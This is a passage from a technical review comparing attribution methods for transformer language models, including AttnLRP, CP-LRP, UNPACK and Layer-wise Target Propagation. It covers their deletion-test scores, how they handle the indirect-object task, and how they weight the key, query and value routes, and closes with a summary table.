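Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a test that doesn't rely on grammar for the right answer. They ranked the words in 300 sentences by credit, then set the words' embeddings to zero one after another, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. If the ranking is good, the prediction collapses much sooner when the top words go first. On GPT-2 small, the gap between the curves for the two removal orders was 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP, so AttnLRP did better, whereas Arras and colleagues found that CP-LRP did better on the same model.

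Both results can be right, because one test covers general next-word prediction and the other covers only agreement. But they show that neither rule is more accurate on every task, even for a single model. Information Flow Routes had a gap of 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK's 0.085. But Jantsch and colleagues found that Information Flow Routes did worse than random on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

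AttnLRP's results also depend on the quantity it starts from. Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that it gave a useful ranking for 99% of sentences when they started from the target's logit minus the average logit, but for 6% when they started from the raw logit, which is around −100 in GPT-2. The agreement score avoids this problem because it is a difference between two logits.

The evidence for the query route is stronger in the earlier task, where GPT-2 small should complete "John gave an apple to" with "Mary", because researchers understand its mechanism fairly well. They found that some heads detect the repeated name and change the queries of later heads, which then do not copy it. We therefore expect a method that traces queries to give the second "John" little credit for predicting "John".

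In prompts without a repeated name, CP-LRP gave the name in that position 73.9% of the credit for predicting itself, and AttnLRP gave it 54.5%. When the name was a repeat, the figures fell to 26.2% and 2.1%. AttnLRP thus captured more of the suppression, as expected if part of it goes through the queries. Chen, Plaat and van Stein caution that no one knows the correct credit here, so a larger fall isn't proof of a better method.

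UNPACK can also trace one branch at a time. Among the inputs to the heads that copy names, the suppressing heads typically ranked first for the query branch and appeared in every run. For the key branch, they typically ranked tenth and appeared in 48% of runs. The rankings left out first-layer heads, which had high credit whether or not a name was repeated. A similar check would help with "albums", where we could change the noun to "album". If its key still got the same credit, we would learn little from that credit about how BERT recognises a plural.

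Jantsch and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the steering routes should count. Using factual questions, they varied the weight given to content (values and their counterpart in the feed-forward blocks) and control (keys, queries and feed-forward gates). Putting 50% to 70% of the weight on content worked best for ranking input words, while about 20% worked best for ranking heads and feed-forward units.

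These percentages are the settings that best predict the effect of deleting something, not the share of influence each route carries. The sweep also changed attention and feed-forward blocks together. But the best balance still differed between ranking words and ranking parts of the network, so there may be no single correct weight for keys.

Jantsch and colleagues compared their default setting with exact activation patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the task with two names. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 of both. But the rank correlation across all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect.

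### The methods side by side

In the table, "by design" marks a result that follows from a method's rules and would be the same for any model.

| Method | Quantity measured | Routes included | Result for skip, key and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gradient path (Du and colleagues) | Weight of the strongest chain of derivatives | All four | For subjects in the small BERT, skip leads in layers 1 to 5 and key leads value in layer 6 |
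| Total gradient by route (Chen, Lin and Yao) | Sensitivity of the training loss | All four | Value exceeds key at the first token; attention barely changes the length of the skip gradient |
| Vector lengths (Kobayashi and colleagues) | Size of what each part adds to a representation | Skip and attention as a whole | Mixing between tokens has less impact than assumed; no separate result for keys |
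| ALTI-Logit (Ferrando and colleagues) | Each word's contribution to the logit | Skip and value | Key gets nothing by design; best at finding the subject in GPT-2 |
| CP-LRP (Arras and colleagues) | Share of the score | Skip and value | Key gets nothing by design; finds the subject less often than AttnLRP in BERT and Llama |
| AttnLRP (Arras and colleagues) | Share of the score | All four | Value keeps half its gradient and key a quarter by design; finds the subject less often than CP-LRP in GPT-2 |
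| UNPACK (Chen, Plaat and van Stein) | Share of the score | All four | Key, query and value get a third each by design |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (Jantsch and colleagues) | Contribution to the logit | All four | Value gets half and key a quarter by design; more weight on control works better for ranking heads and feed-forward units |
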